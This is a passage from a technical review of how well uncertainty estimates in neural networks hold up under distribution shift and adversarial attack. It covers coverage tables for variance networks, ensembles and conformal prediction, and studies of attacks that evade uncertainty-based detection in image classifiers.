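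| Skin lesion area | Austria | Australia | 80 | 82 | 71 |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Two collections | A third, from a different institution | 59 | 55 | 84 |
| Building area, from the air | Austin and Chicago | Rural Austria | 70 | 81 | 64 |

Without a shift, all five methods covered about 90% of the true values. On the six real datasets, none of them reached 90%. Coverage was closest to 90% on the brain scans, which came from a random split of one collection, and on the satellite images, where both sets of countries are in Africa. Gustafsson and colleagues repeated most of the tests with 80% and 95% intervals and found a similar pattern.

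The intervals did much worse on the unfamiliar images than these averages suggest. About half of the possible counts in Cells-Tails lie inside the training range. If the variance network still covered 90% of the images with those counts, they contributed 45 percentage points of its 54% overall coverage, and it covered only about 19% of the other images. The same calculation for ChairAngle-Tails gives about 7% coverage on angles outside the training range. Such low coverage is not surprising, because the network's intervals on familiar Cells-Tails images extended only about 8 cells either side of the prediction on average. If it predicted 150, its highest training count, for an image with 198 cells, it would miss by 48.

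Gustafsson and colleagues also increased the shift gradually, widening the range of test counts in steps until it matched Cells-Tails. Coverage fell at every step, as it did when they gradually widened the gap in the chair angles. Part of the decline in the counting test occurs because widening the test range lowers the share of counts inside the training range, from 79% at the first step to 66%, 57% and finally 50%. Coverage would therefore fall even if the intervals did equally badly on every unfamiliar image.

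The conformal intervals have a mathematical guarantee of coverage only if the test images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. When the distributions differed, the intervals covered only 60% of heart volumes. Gustafsson and colleagues warn that such guarantees can make people trust a method too much.

But on the tissue images, conformal prediction did best, with 84% coverage against 59% for the variance network. Its intervals have a fixed width, so the ordinary network's errors cannot have grown much. Unless the shift made the variance network's mean predictions worse by far more than the ordinary network's, its low coverage must come mainly from intervals that were too narrow on the new images. Quantile regression, which also learns its widths, covered 68%. The ensemble of ordinary networks covered 81%, perhaps because the disagreement between its members doesn't include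 the noise in the data, so more of its width came from the constant added on the held-out set. Gustafsson and colleagues say it is unclear why the methods with varying widths performed poorly here.

Two years later, *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reported similar results for ensembles of variance networks trained with β-NLL, the loss that restores some of the influence of badly fitted points. With a target of 95%, coverage was 94.8% on Cells, 57.7% on Cells-Tails, 72.2% on Cells-Gap, 83.4% on skin lesions and 84.7% on buildings. The ordinary negative log-likelihood gave substantially worse results overall, but even with β-NLL, coverage fell well below the target under shift.

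### Rejecting images with a high variance

Even if the intervals are too narrow, the variance could be useful as a warning. Gustafsson and colleagues tested this by rejecting the variance network's predictions when the predicted variance was above a threshold. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the held-out images. If the shift did not affect the predicted variance, the same threshold would also accept about 95% of the test images.

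They compared this with two scores based on the network's features, the 512 numbers that ResNet34 computes from each image before the final layers turn them into a prediction. One score is the average distance to the ten nearest training images in this feature space. The other is the density under a mixture of four Gaussians fitted to the training features, and it is low where training images are rare. The table shows the share of test images accepted and the coverage on those images, in percent.

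| Dataset | Coverage without rejection | Accepted, by variance | Coverage, by variance | Accepted, by density | Coverage, by density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | 54 | 69 | 69 | 54 | 89 |
| Cells-Gap | 66 | 97 | 65 | 49 | 89 |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 62 | 92 | 65 | 66 | 90 |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 69 | 98 | 69 | 65 | 91 |
| Wealth | 84 | 93 | 85 | 94 | 85 |
| Heart volume | 73 | 69 | 75 | 71 | 75 |
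| Brain tumours | 87 | 98 | 88 | 97 | 88 |
| Skin lesions | 80 | 78 | 80 | 85 | 82 |
| Cell nuclei | 59 | 99.9 | 59 | 91 | 60 |
| Buildings | 70 | 71 | 73 | 65 | 77 |

The predicted variance failed on the two datasets with a gap. About half of the counts in Cells-Gap and a third of the angles in ChairAngle-Gap were absent from training, yet the network accepted 97% and 98% of the images. On the tissue images, coverage fell to 59%, yet the network accepted 99.9% of them, so a doctor who used the variance to choose which images to check would have checked almost none. Variances above the threshold were about forty times rarer on these images than on the familiar ones.

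On heart volumes, skin lesions and buildings, the network rejected between 22% and 31% of images, many more than usual, but coverage on the remaining images rose by at most three percentage points. Rejecting images raises coverage only if they had lower coverage than the others. A higher variance also widens the interval, so some rejected images may already have had intervals wide enough for their errors, while many accepted images did not.

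Ensemble disagreement was a better warning on the chair images. The ensemble of variance networks rejected images on which its members' predicted means disagreed too much. On ChairAngle-Gap, it accepted 77% of images, and coverage rose from 73% to 79%. On the tissue images, it accepted 95%, and coverage rose by less than one percentage point. On Cells-Gap, it accepted 91%, and coverage fell from 71% to 68%. Coverage also fell on heart volumes, from 80% to 76%, which implies that coverage was about 87% on the rejected images, higher than on those the ensemble kept.

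The density score worked almost perfectly on the synthetic datasets, so the network's features must have contained the information needed to recognise the unfamiliar images. The network's variance output did not use this information, and the training loss did not reward using it.

The density score helped much less on the real datasets. For heart volumes, it rejected 29% of the images and raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. The distance score reduced coverage on buildings from 70% to 65%. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain why the results differed from those on the synthetic datasets, but suggested that real images may need a better model of which inputs are likely. Changing the number of neighbours or Gaussian distributions made no consistent difference.

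Another possible reason is that unfamiliar inputs are not always hard. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a classifier with one input, trained only on examples near the boundary between two classes. Test inputs far from the boundary are unfamiliar but easy, because the classifier has learned where the boundary lies. If the training examples instead all lie far from the boundary, the unfamiliar inputs near it are hard. Distance from the training data cannot distinguish these cases. It can still be informative when errors do grow. *MOOD* (2026) found that, for predictions of material properties, distance and density scores responded most strongly to the loss of accuracy.

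### Variance networks in object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a photograph. Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, turned three common detectors, DETR, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, into variance networks that also predict how uncertain each box's position is. They trained them on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object categories. The test data included COCO photographs, the same photographs with 18 kinds of artificial corruption at three strengths, and photographs from another collection, OpenImages, some with objects from COCO's categories and some without.

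The negative log-likelihood caused trouble even on familiar photographs. It penalises a variance that is too small more than one that is too large, and during training DETR and RetinaNet compute the loss on many badly placed boxes. These two detectors learned high variances for all boxes, good or bad. Harakeh and Waslander therefore tried a different loss, the energy score. It draws random boxes from the predicted distribution and computes

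energy score = (average distance from the random boxes to the true box) − ½ (average distance between the random boxes).

The first term rewards random boxes close to the true one, and the second stops the network from shrinking the variance to zero. Like the negative log-likelihood, this score is lowest in expectation for the true distribution, but it penalises a variance that is too large more than one that is too small.

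Calibration error is the gap between the coverage a network predicts and the coverage it achieves, measured over many interval sizes. On familiar photographs, changing the loss reduced this error from 0.051 to 0.007 for DETR and from 0.024 to 0.006 for RetinaNet. Faster R-CNN, which trains on the fewest badly placed boxes, had an error of about 0.005 with either loss.

On the OpenImages photographs of familiar categories, calibration error more than doubled for all three detectors trained with the energy score, to between 0.012 and 0.017. It fell to 0.033 for DETR and 0.018 for RetinaNet when they were trained with the negative log-likelihood. Variances that were too high on photographs like those in the training set may have suited the new ones better. A network can therefore appear well calibrated under a shift because two faults partly cancel out. Scores for the whole predicted distribution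 got worse under shift for every detector.

The variance estimates of two detectors, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, also became misleading when errors were larger than those in training. Both detectors learn mostly from boxes whose overlap with the true box (the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover) is between 0.5 and 0.9. Within this range, worse boxes had higher uncertainty. Below 0.5 the relationship reversed, so the worst boxes had lower uncertainty than mediocre ones. DETR learns from boxes with every degree of overlap, and its uncertainty rose steadily with the error. The photographs were all familiar, so a variance can be misleading even on ordinary inputs if the network trains on too narrow a range of errors.

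However, on photographs with none of the training categories, the detectors assigned their boxes higher uncertainty than on any other data, whichever loss they were trained with. Harakeh and Waslander conclude that variance networks can reliably output higher uncertainty on out-of-distribution images. This result is more favourable than the one on Cells-Gap, where nearly all unfamiliar images were accepted, and it shows that the variance can rise on unfamiliar inputs. But it concerns false positives, which are boxes that match no labelled object. These boxes have no true position, so nobody can tell whether the variance rose enough.

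In *Can We Trust You?*, Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) tested whether a correction learned on familiar data carries over to new data. They trained a variance network to locate cars from laser scans in KITTI, a driving dataset, and then fitted two corrections on held-out KITTI scans. One divides each predicted variance by a constant. The other, isotonic regression, replaces each predicted probability with the observed frequency. Isotonic regression reduced the average calibration error on other KITTI scans from 0.159 to 0.011.

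Feng and colleagues then applied the same network to nuScenes, a dataset with different locations, weather and sensors. Without a correction, the average error was 0.218, counting both the detector's confidence that an object is a car and the six numbers that describe its box. The KITTI corrections reduced the error to 0.126 and 0.120. Refitting them on 1% of the nuScenes data reduced it to 0.078 and 0.030. These results suggest that a small sample of labelled data from the new setting can reduce the error more than a large sample from the old one.

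### Weather and engineering data

Similar tests are possible with measurements instead of images. *Shifts* (2021) includes a large dataset from the Yandex weather service. The task is to predict the air temperature at a given place and time from station measurements and weather models, and the data drift over time. The baseline models are ensembles of boosted decision trees, so the results may not carry over to neural networks.

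Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, tested decision trees that, like variance networks, predict a mean and a variance and learn from the negative log-likelihood. They grouped the predictions by predicted variance and compared each group's typical error with its typical predicted standard deviation. The average gap was 3.55 times the predicted standard deviation for a single model and 1.08 times for an ensemble of ten. Overestimating the variance can produce a gap of at most one predicted standard deviation, so the single model must have greatly underestimated the variance in at least some groups.

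Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, with a target of 95% coverage and three levels of shift. At the first level, the test data are a random sample from the same range as the training data. At the second, they lean towards one end of that range but still overlap with the training data. At the third, they come from conditions that were rare or absent in training, such as concrete more than 28 days old when all the training samples were younger, or a power plant's output in the hottest quarter of its recorded hours. The table gives the average coverage for five of the methods, in percent.

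| Method | No shift | Moderate shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five variance networks | 96 | 91 | 60 |
| Variance network with dropout sampling | 96 | 93 | 65 |
| Boosted trees that predict a mean and variance | 88 | 81 | 40 |
| Conformal prediction with a fixed width | 96 | 89 | 48 |
| Gaussian process | 93 | 87 | 70 |

Lawal and colleagues did not test a variance network on its own. The closest equivalent is the boosted trees, which have no estimate of epistemic uncertainty and had the lowest coverage under severe shift. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance is designed to grow with distance from the training data, did better than the ensemble. But its intervals were wider, averaging 56% of the target's full range under severe shift, against 41% for the ensemble. In one run on data from a ship's engine, its intervals covered every test value but were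 about twice as wide as the target's full range, which is too wide to be useful.

The ensemble still ranked its errors fairly well under severe shift, with a typical correlation of 0.65 between interval width and error, even though coverage was only 60%. Its members tended to disagree more where they were wrong, but the intervals were still too narrow. This fits the theory of how ensembles extrapolate. Consistent with this, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that a standard ensemble's epistemic uncertainty rose more under shift than that of dropout sampling or an ensemble with shared weights.

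Because the ensemble's ranking remained reliable, rescaling its widths might restore coverage, but Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor fitted on familiar data would work. Their tuning results are discouraging. When they chose each method's settings by its performance on held-out familiar data, the improvement carried over to test data with no shift or a moderate one. Under severe shift, the correlation between improvements on familiar and test data was only 0.04.

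One version of conformal prediction avoided most of the failures by returning no finite interval when too few calibration examples resembled the test input. The method gives such examples more weight. On the five datasets whose test inputs lay outside the training range, it returned no finite interval 98% of the time on average. Even so, its intervals covered only 67% of the few concrete samples that received one.

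### How the kind of shift affects the result

A shift can change the inputs, the targets or the relationship between them, and each affects the variance differently. In Cells-Tails, an image with 100 cells looks the same in training and testing, and only the range of counts changes. In the tissue data, laboratories prepare and stain their samples differently, so the same amount of nuclei can look different. A network may fail on Cells-Tails because its mean cannot extrapolate to higher counts, and on the tissue data because a change in colour distorts its predictions. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Regression under Target Shift* (2025) treats a change in the distribution of targets as a separate problem and develops conformal intervals for it, using examples from the new distribution.

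The hardest case for any predicted variance is a change in the relationship between inputs and targets. Lawal and colleagues trained models to convert the readings of a cheap air-quality sensor into carbon monoxide levels, using data from before December, and then tested them on the following winter. For each type of reading, at most 1.6% of the winter values fell outside the training range, but cold weather and the sensor's ageing had changed the carbon monoxide level that a given set of readings indicated. In one run, the intervals from the ensemble of variance networks contained between 77% and 84% of true values each month from December to March, compared with at least 93% before. A variance network always outputs the same variance for the same input, so its variance cannot rise when identical readings start to correspond to a different carbon monoxide level.

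This failure was still mild compared with those under extrapolation. Across the 11 methods that always gave an interval, coverage averaged 81% on the air-quality data and a similar dataset of aircraft engines with a new type of fault, but 46% on the five extrapolation datasets. Across all the datasets, coverage fell most where the prediction error had grown most. Measuring the error on a few labelled examples from the new conditions can therefore reveal a problem that the variance does not show. Some newer methods assume such examples are available. For example, *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) reuses the heart-volume data but draws its calibration images from the shifted set. Gustafsson and colleagues set a harder task, because they gave the methods no labelled examples of the larger volumes.

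Average coverage can also hide failures under a moderate shift. The ensemble in the engineering study covered 91% overall but only 81% in the worst group of inputs on each dataset, so its failure rate in that group was about twice the overall rate. On three of the datasets, the groups were bands of the variable that shifted, and the worst band was furthest from the training data.

In all these experiments, the test data differed from the training data in place, time, equipment or operating range, or covered a range of values the researchers had left out of training. The researchers did not search for individual inputs with low variance and high error, as an attacker can. Coverage of 60% on such data therefore does not guarantee any minimum coverage for the same network under attack.

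## Attacks aimed only at the prediction: does the uncertainty rise?

The simplest adversarial test is to change an input until the prediction is wrong, then check whether the uncertainty has risen. Many researchers expected it to rise, which would expose the attack. Smith and Gal (2018) explain this expectation in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. Natural images may occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, and an attack may work by pushing an image outside that part, where the training data do not constrain the network. If uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, it should be high on the attacked image.

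This requires that attacked inputs lie away from the training distribution and that the uncertainty rises there. The experiments on shifted data already cast doubt on the second condition, since one variance network accepted 99.9% of unfamiliar tissue images. In a variance network, moreover, an attack on the mean changes the variance only as a side effect. Let s be the log of the predicted variance. A one-step attack that raises the mean moves each input value by ε in the direction that raises μ, so s changes by about

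Δs ≈ ε Σᵢ sign(∂μ/∂xᵢ) · ∂s/∂xᵢ.

Suppose a network has two inputs, the gradient of the mean is (3, −1), and the gradient of the log variance s is (0.5, 2). With ε = 0.1, the attack raises the mean by 0.4 and changes s by 0.1 × (0.5 − 2) = −0.15, so the variance falls by 14%. If the gradient of s had the opposite sign, the variance would rise by 16%. Either could happen, because the training data barely constrain these gradients in directions where the data do not vary.

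### Evidential regression on indoor scenes

The main evidence for the hopeful view in regression comes from Amini and colleagues, who compared their evidential network with dropout sampling and an ensemble on depth estimation. They trained the evidential network on more than 27,000 pairs of photographs and depth maps of indoor scenes. On new indoor scenes, its calibration error was 0.033, against 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. These figures cover only familiar kinds of images, though they are often what makes the method look trustworthy.

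For unfamiliar images, Amini and colleagues used outdoor driving scenes. They recorded the average entropy of each image's predictions, which measures how spread out the predicted distribution is. The entropy was clearly higher for outdoor scenes than for indoor ones, by about as much as with the other two methods. But they didn't compare the depth errors, so the test shows that the network's uncertainty distinguished outdoor scenes from indoor ones, not that its intervals were wide enough.

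They then attacked the indoor test images with FGSM at increasing strengths. The depth error of all three methods grew, and so did their epistemic uncertainty. In an example image, the evidential network's uncertainty was also concentrated on the pixels where its depth estimates were worst. These results fit the hypothesis, but they are weak evidence because FGSM takes only a single step and the attack was not designed to keep the uncertainty low. Amini and colleagues also did not report calibration under attack, so the uncertainty may have risen by much less than the error. They say that they did not intend the experiment as a defence against state-of-the-art attacks, and in a reply to reviewers they describe FGSM as a basic method for producing additional out-of-distribution samples.

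In the same reply, the researchers concede that the method does not guarantee high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data. In a smaller experiment, they trained networks on noisy points from the curve y = x³ between x = −4 and x = 4 and tested them between x = −6 and x = 6. As they weakened the penalty on evidence for wrong predictions, the epistemic uncertainty outside the training range fell towards zero, so the rise in uncertainty depended on how strong they made the penalty.

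The FGSM result also does not cover an ordinary variance network, because Amini and colleagues tracked epistemic uncertainty under attack. They compared aleatoric estimates with those of a variance network on the cubic curve. The estimates agreed closely inside the training range and varied much more outside it. Amini and colleagues told the reviewers that they did not expect consistent results where there were no training data.

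### Early results with Bayesian classifiers

Most of the other evidence comes from Bayesian neural networks for classification, which learn a distribution over weights instead of a single set of weights. To make a prediction, they draw several sets of weights and average the resulting class probabilities. Dropout sampling is one way to approximate this.

Researchers measure the uncertainty of such a network in two main ways. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual draws, which leaves only the disagreement between them:

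mutual information = entropy of the average − average of the entropies.

Suppose two draws assign two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69. Each draw has an entropy of 0.33, so the mutual information is 0.37. If both draws had given (0.5, 0.5), the entropy would still be 0.69 but the mutual information would be zero. Mutual information is therefore the better measure of epistemic uncertainty.

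Several 2017 studies were encouraging. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) reported that the uncertainty of dropout networks could separate attacked images from ordinary ones. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) combined dropout uncertainty with a density score on the network's features. Its detector scored 0.926, where 0.5 is chance.

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, used FGSM to attack four kinds of Bayesian network on handwritten digits. Stronger attacks raised both measures of uncertainty and a third based on how often the draws disagreed about the class. The same happened when they attacked a separate ordinary network and gave the resulting images to the Bayesian ones. Random noise raised the uncertainty in a similar way, which Rawat and colleagues took as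 a sign that the networks treated attacked images as far from the training data. But the similarity also suggests that the uncertainty was responding to the crude, noise-like change that FGSM makes, and a more careful attack might not make such a change. One of the four networks was also highly confident on some images of pure noise, so its uncertainty did not reliably rise on inputs far from the training data.

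Smith and Gal used a harder task, telling cats from dogs in realistic photographs. They measured how often an attacked image had higher uncertainty than an untouched image or one with random noise added. The table gives their results for a dropout network at the smaller of two attack budgets.

| Attack | Attacks that changed the predicted class | Detection score, entropy | Detection score, mutual information |
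|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Basic iterative method | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum iterative method | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Mutual information was modestly useful for detecting the iterative attacks and almost useless for detecting FGSM. Entropy was misleading under the iterative attacks: it was lower on the attacked image in more than nine out of ten comparisons. Smith and Gal explain this as a side effect of the attack, which changes the predicted class by raising the probability of a wrong one. A distribution with most of its weight on one class has low entropy. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so a sufficiently confident error makes both low. With two classes and an average probability of 0.99 for the wrong one, both measures are at most 0.056.

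They also used a second network to turn points on a two-dimensional map into images of digits, and searched the map for points where the dropout network was certain. Some of these points produced meaningless shapes, which the dropout network still classified with high confidence. They call these points holes in the uncertainty, and combining several dropout networks removed some of them.

### Stronger attacks that still ignore the uncertainty

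Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found several errors in the code behind Smith and Gal's modest success with mutual information. The code cropped the noisy images wrongly, let statistics from the test batch influence the predictions, and converted the outputs to probabilities twice when computing the attack. After they corrected these errors, detection was no better than random, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

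They then ran their own tests on a set of images, half clean and half attacked. They rejected the images with the highest entropy first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If a network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked one wrongly, a detector that rejects all the attacked images first scores 87.5%, one that rejects at random scores 50%, and one that rejects all the clean images first scores 12.5%. Two of the attacks, FGSM and PGD, targeted only the prediction. A third, PGD+, took 40 steps against the prediction and then 40 more to lower the uncertainty.

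| Images and type of Bayesian network | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 87 | 63 | 60 |
| Digits, dropout | 83 | 25 | 27 |
| Digits, function-space variational inference | 89 | 39 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77 | 23 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, function-space variational inference | 85 | 21 | 20 |

Against FGSM, the uncertainty seemed to work well. Part of that success is misleading on CIFAR-10, because the two networks still classified 26% and 44% of the FGSM images correctly, so keeping those images did no harm. On the digits, the dropout network got only 10% of them right, so most of its score must come from detecting attacked images. Against PGD, the same network scored well below random, meaning it tended to reject clean images before attacked ones. Like FGSM, PGD targeted only the prediction, but it took more steps towards a wrong answer.

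Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slowest and most exact of the methods, did better than random on digits even against PGD+. This somewhat supports the idea that better Bayesian inference helps, but on clothing images the method scored 48% against PGD. It is also practical only for small networks.

These results do not apply directly to a variance network. In classification, a more confident error means lower entropy, so a stronger attack on the prediction tends to lower the uncertainty even without targeting it. In regression, the mean can move by any amount without changing the variance. More attack steps against the mean could therefore raise the variance, lower it or leave it unchanged, and we cannot tell which from an FGSM result.

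The effect also varies among classifiers. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) found that measures of epistemic uncertainty were the best detectors of PGD attacks but not of FGSM attacks. It also tested the opposite rule, flagging images with unusually low uncertainty, but noted that an attacker could evade this rule by keeping the uncertainty close to its original value. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) found that attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, lowered its uncertainty on most of the 16 datasets tested.

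Other recent studies report a rise. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), both FGSM and PGD increased the uncertainty of a dropout classifier. In *AEGIS* (2026), an evidential classifier had an average entropy of 0.23 on clean images, 1.12 under FGSM and 1.45 under PGD. Its calibration error also rose from 1.8 to 6.1 under PGD, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy less well.

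### When the rise depends on a penalty

Pandey and colleagues showed that the training penalty can determine whether an evidential classifier's uncertainty rises at all. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 and attacked them with FGSM at increasing strengths. They measured uncertainty by vacuity, which is the number of classes divided by the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. Each parameter is 1 plus the evidence for that class. With 100 classes, vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when the total evidence is 900.

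In the network trained without a penalty on evidence for wrong classes, accuracy fell as the attack grew stronger, but vacuity stayed low, as if the network had ample evidence for its wrong answers. This happened under a weak, one-step attack, a test that many other networks had passed. With a stronger penalty, vacuity rose under attack, but accuracy fell. This is the usual penalty, which pulls the output towards a uniform distribution, not the extra term that Pandey and colleagues propose to keep the network learning.

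In their results on clean images, an evidential classifier with one strong setting of the penalty was only 34.3% accurate and gave almost equal probabilities to all classes for many images. Its calibration error was just 1.6% because its confidence was also low. With the extra term, accuracy was about 70%, but the calibration error was 26.4% because the network was now underconfident. High uncertainty on attacked images is therefore useful only if uncertainty on clean images stays low.

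### Inputs that are wrong, confident and certain

Gaussian processes should be the models most likely to become more uncertain under attack, because their variance usually grows with distance from the training data. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) tested Gaussian process classifiers by rejecting any input whose uncertainty fell outside the range of 95% of ordinary inputs. This worked quite well against most attacks on a spam filter. Results were mixed for attacks on a classifier that tells the digit 1 from 9, and poor for attacks on classifiers that tell 3 from 8 or detect malware.

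A year later, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, built inputs to defeat such a check. They searched for the smallest change δ to an input x that satisfied two conditions:

- The classifier's confidence in the wrong class is above 0.95.
- The uncertainty at x + δ is no higher than at x.

The search for these "high-confidence, low-uncertainty" examples succeeded on every input in five two-class tasks covering spam, digits and clothing, although the confidence often ended just short of the target, at about 0.948. Most of the altered images still looked like the originals.

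Hiding the attack from the uncertainty estimate required little or no additional change to the inputs. For 3 against 8, the average size of the change was 0.029 without the uncertainty condition and 0.030 with it. For 1 against 9 it was 0.053 either way, and for spam it rose from 0.006 to 0.008. A Bayesian neural network that was not used to find the altered inputs also misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. By contrast, its uncertainty was generally high when it misclassified inputs from a standard prediction attack on an ordinary network.

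These tasks were small, and the Gaussian process learned from only 750 examples, but the results still refute the general claim that any input that causes a model to make an error must also give it high uncertainty. An attacker who includes the uncertainty in the search can find errors that an attack aimed only at the prediction would miss, as Kopetzki and colleagues also did with Dirichlet networks.

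That asymmetry limits what a prediction attack can show. An attacker who knows about the uncertainty estimate wants the input with the lowest uncertainty among all those within the attack budget on which the prediction is badly wrong. A prediction attack finds one of these inputs without regard to its uncertainty, so the uncertainty it reaches is only an upper bound on the lowest possible. If that uncertainty is low, the attack has shown that the estimate fails for that network and budget. If it is high, as in the evidential depth experiment, another badly wrong prediction within the budget could still have low uncertainty.

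A detector can catch far more adversarial examples when the attack targets only the prediction than when it is also designed to evade the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested a detector based on dropout uncertainty on handwritten digits, and it caught 75% of the examples made by a strong attack on the prediction alone. When the same attack also targeted the detector, the detector still caught 60%, because the attack's gradients were a poor guide to fooling both the network and the detector. Only a redesigned attack reached the 98% success rate against dropout sampling mentioned earlier. A defender who stopped after either of the first two tests would have concluded that the uncertainty was a useful safeguard.

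## Attacks aimed at the uncertainty of classifiers

An attacker with access to a network's gradients can search for low uncertainty as directly as for a wrong prediction. Much of the evidence on such attacks concerns classifiers. Kopetzki and colleagues carried out the first large study in 2020 and revised it in 2021. *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data*, Charpentier's 2024 doctoral thesis, contains the later version and gives the number of attack settings as more than 138,800. The two versions report the same attack results but test different defences.

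### Four Dirichlet networks

The study compares four Dirichlet networks, which learn when to be uncertain in different ways:

- PostNet estimates how common an input's features are in the training data and outputs little evidence where they are rare.
- PriorNet, the design of Malinin and Gales, also trains on a second dataset of unfamiliar inputs, for which it learns to output a flat distribution.
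- DDNet learns to reproduce the spread of predictions from an ensemble, here of five networks.
- EvNet is an evidential classifier that learns from the squared error between its probabilities and the true class.

Kopetzki and colleagues trained the classifiers on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and two tables of measurements, one describing small patches of images and the other the electric current in a motor. They also chose unfamiliar inputs for each dataset, including photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection for CIFAR-10 and classes left out of training for the tables.

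The attack radius limits the Euclidean distance between the original input and the altered one. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. An attack of radius 0.2 spread evenly over them changes each value by 0.0036, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. At radius 0.5, each value changes by about 2.3 steps.

The main measure of uncertainty was differential entropy, which is highest when the Dirichlet distribution is flat. With three classes, it is −0.7 for parameters (1, 1, 1) and −4.5 for (100, 100, 100).

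### Telling correct predictions from wrong ones

Kopetzki and colleagues first used PGD to attack only the predictions, and asked whether low uncertainty still indicated a correct answer. They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve. They ranked the predictions from most to least certain and, at each correct prediction, calculated the precision, which is the share of predictions correct so far. The score is the average of these precisions, and 100 is perfect.

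This score has a weakness, because random uncertainty gives a precision close to the network's accuracy, which is therefore the chance level. An attack that makes more predictions wrong lowers the score even if the uncertainty is as informative as before. The table gives the scores on CIFAR-10, with the accuracy in brackets.

| Network | No attack | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
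| PostNet | 98.7 (89.5) | 88.6 (73.5) | 56.2 (51.7) | 7.8 (13.2) |
| PriorNet | 92.9 (88.2) | 77.7 (77.8) | 60.5 (68.4) | 37.6 (54.0) |
| DDNet | 97.6 (86.1) | 91.8 (73.9) | 78.3 (59.1) | 18.1 (20.5) |
| EvNet | 97.9 (89.8) | 85.9 (71.7) | 57.2 (48.8) | 10.2 (11.5) |

PostNet's score fell by 42.5 points at radius 0.2, but the chance level also fell by 37.8 points. PostNet's uncertainty still got worse, since its score covered 88% of the distance between chance and a perfect 100 without an attack and only 9% at radius 0.2. DDNet still covered 47% at that radius, so its uncertainty remained useful. At radius 0.5, all four networks scored below chance, so their wrong predictions tended to look more certain than their correct ones. PriorNet kept the highest accuracy under attack, but its uncertainty was already no better than chance at radius 0.1.

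The results depended heavily on the data. On the motor measurements, an attack of radius 0.1 reduced PostNet's accuracy from 98.3% to 13.1%, and all four networks scored below chance. On digits, every network was still more than 96% accurate at radius 0.5.

Kopetzki and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty could separate attacked inputs from untouched ones. With equal numbers of each, random guessing scores 50 and the lowest possible score is 30.7. On CIFAR-10, PostNet scored 66.9 at radius 0.2 but 32.9 at radius 1, so its uncertainty was lower for nearly all the attacked photographs than for the untouched ones. The four networks scored between 63 and 70 against the weaker FGSM attack at radius 1.

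They conclude that none of the networks reliably detects attacks on the prediction. On digits, however, DDNet scored 96.0 for detecting attacks at radius 2, which cut its accuracy to 48.8%. Its uncertainty rose on the attacked digits but did not show which ones the network had misclassified. The score for that was 50.2, close to the chance level of 48.8.

### Making familiar inputs look unfamiliar

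In their uncertainty attacks, Kopetzki and colleagues either raised the differential entropy on familiar inputs to make them look unfamiliar, or lowered it on unfamiliar inputs to make them look familiar. They attacked one group at a time, then checked whether the uncertainty still separated the two.

PostNet's precision-recall score for distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers fell from 81.8 to 47.2 when the photographs were attacked at radius 0.2, and to 22.4 at radius 0.5. Lost accuracy cannot explain this fall, because the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images stayed the same. The study also reports a score that doesn't depend on the mix. It is the percentage of comparisons in which a random unfamiliar image has higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, with 50 expected by chance.

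| Network | No attack | Familiar images attacked, radius 0.2 | Familiar images attacked, radius 0.5 | Unfamiliar images attacked, radius 0.2 | Unfamiliar images attacked, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 87.0 | 56.3 | 30.2 | 54.3 | 33.5 |
| PriorNet | 62.4 | 35.9 | 13.8 | 35.6 | 14.8 |
| DDNet | 87.0 | 63.6 | 29.3 | 66.1 | 26.2 |
| EvNet | 88.0 | 51.7 | 24.6 | 60.7 | 47.9 |

At radius 0.5, every network was more likely to be uncertain about the familiar image than about the house number. The digits were again much harder to attack. PostNet's score for distinguishing digits from Japanese characters was 91.6 without an attack and 91.5 at radius 0.5, and it fell below chance only at radius 2.

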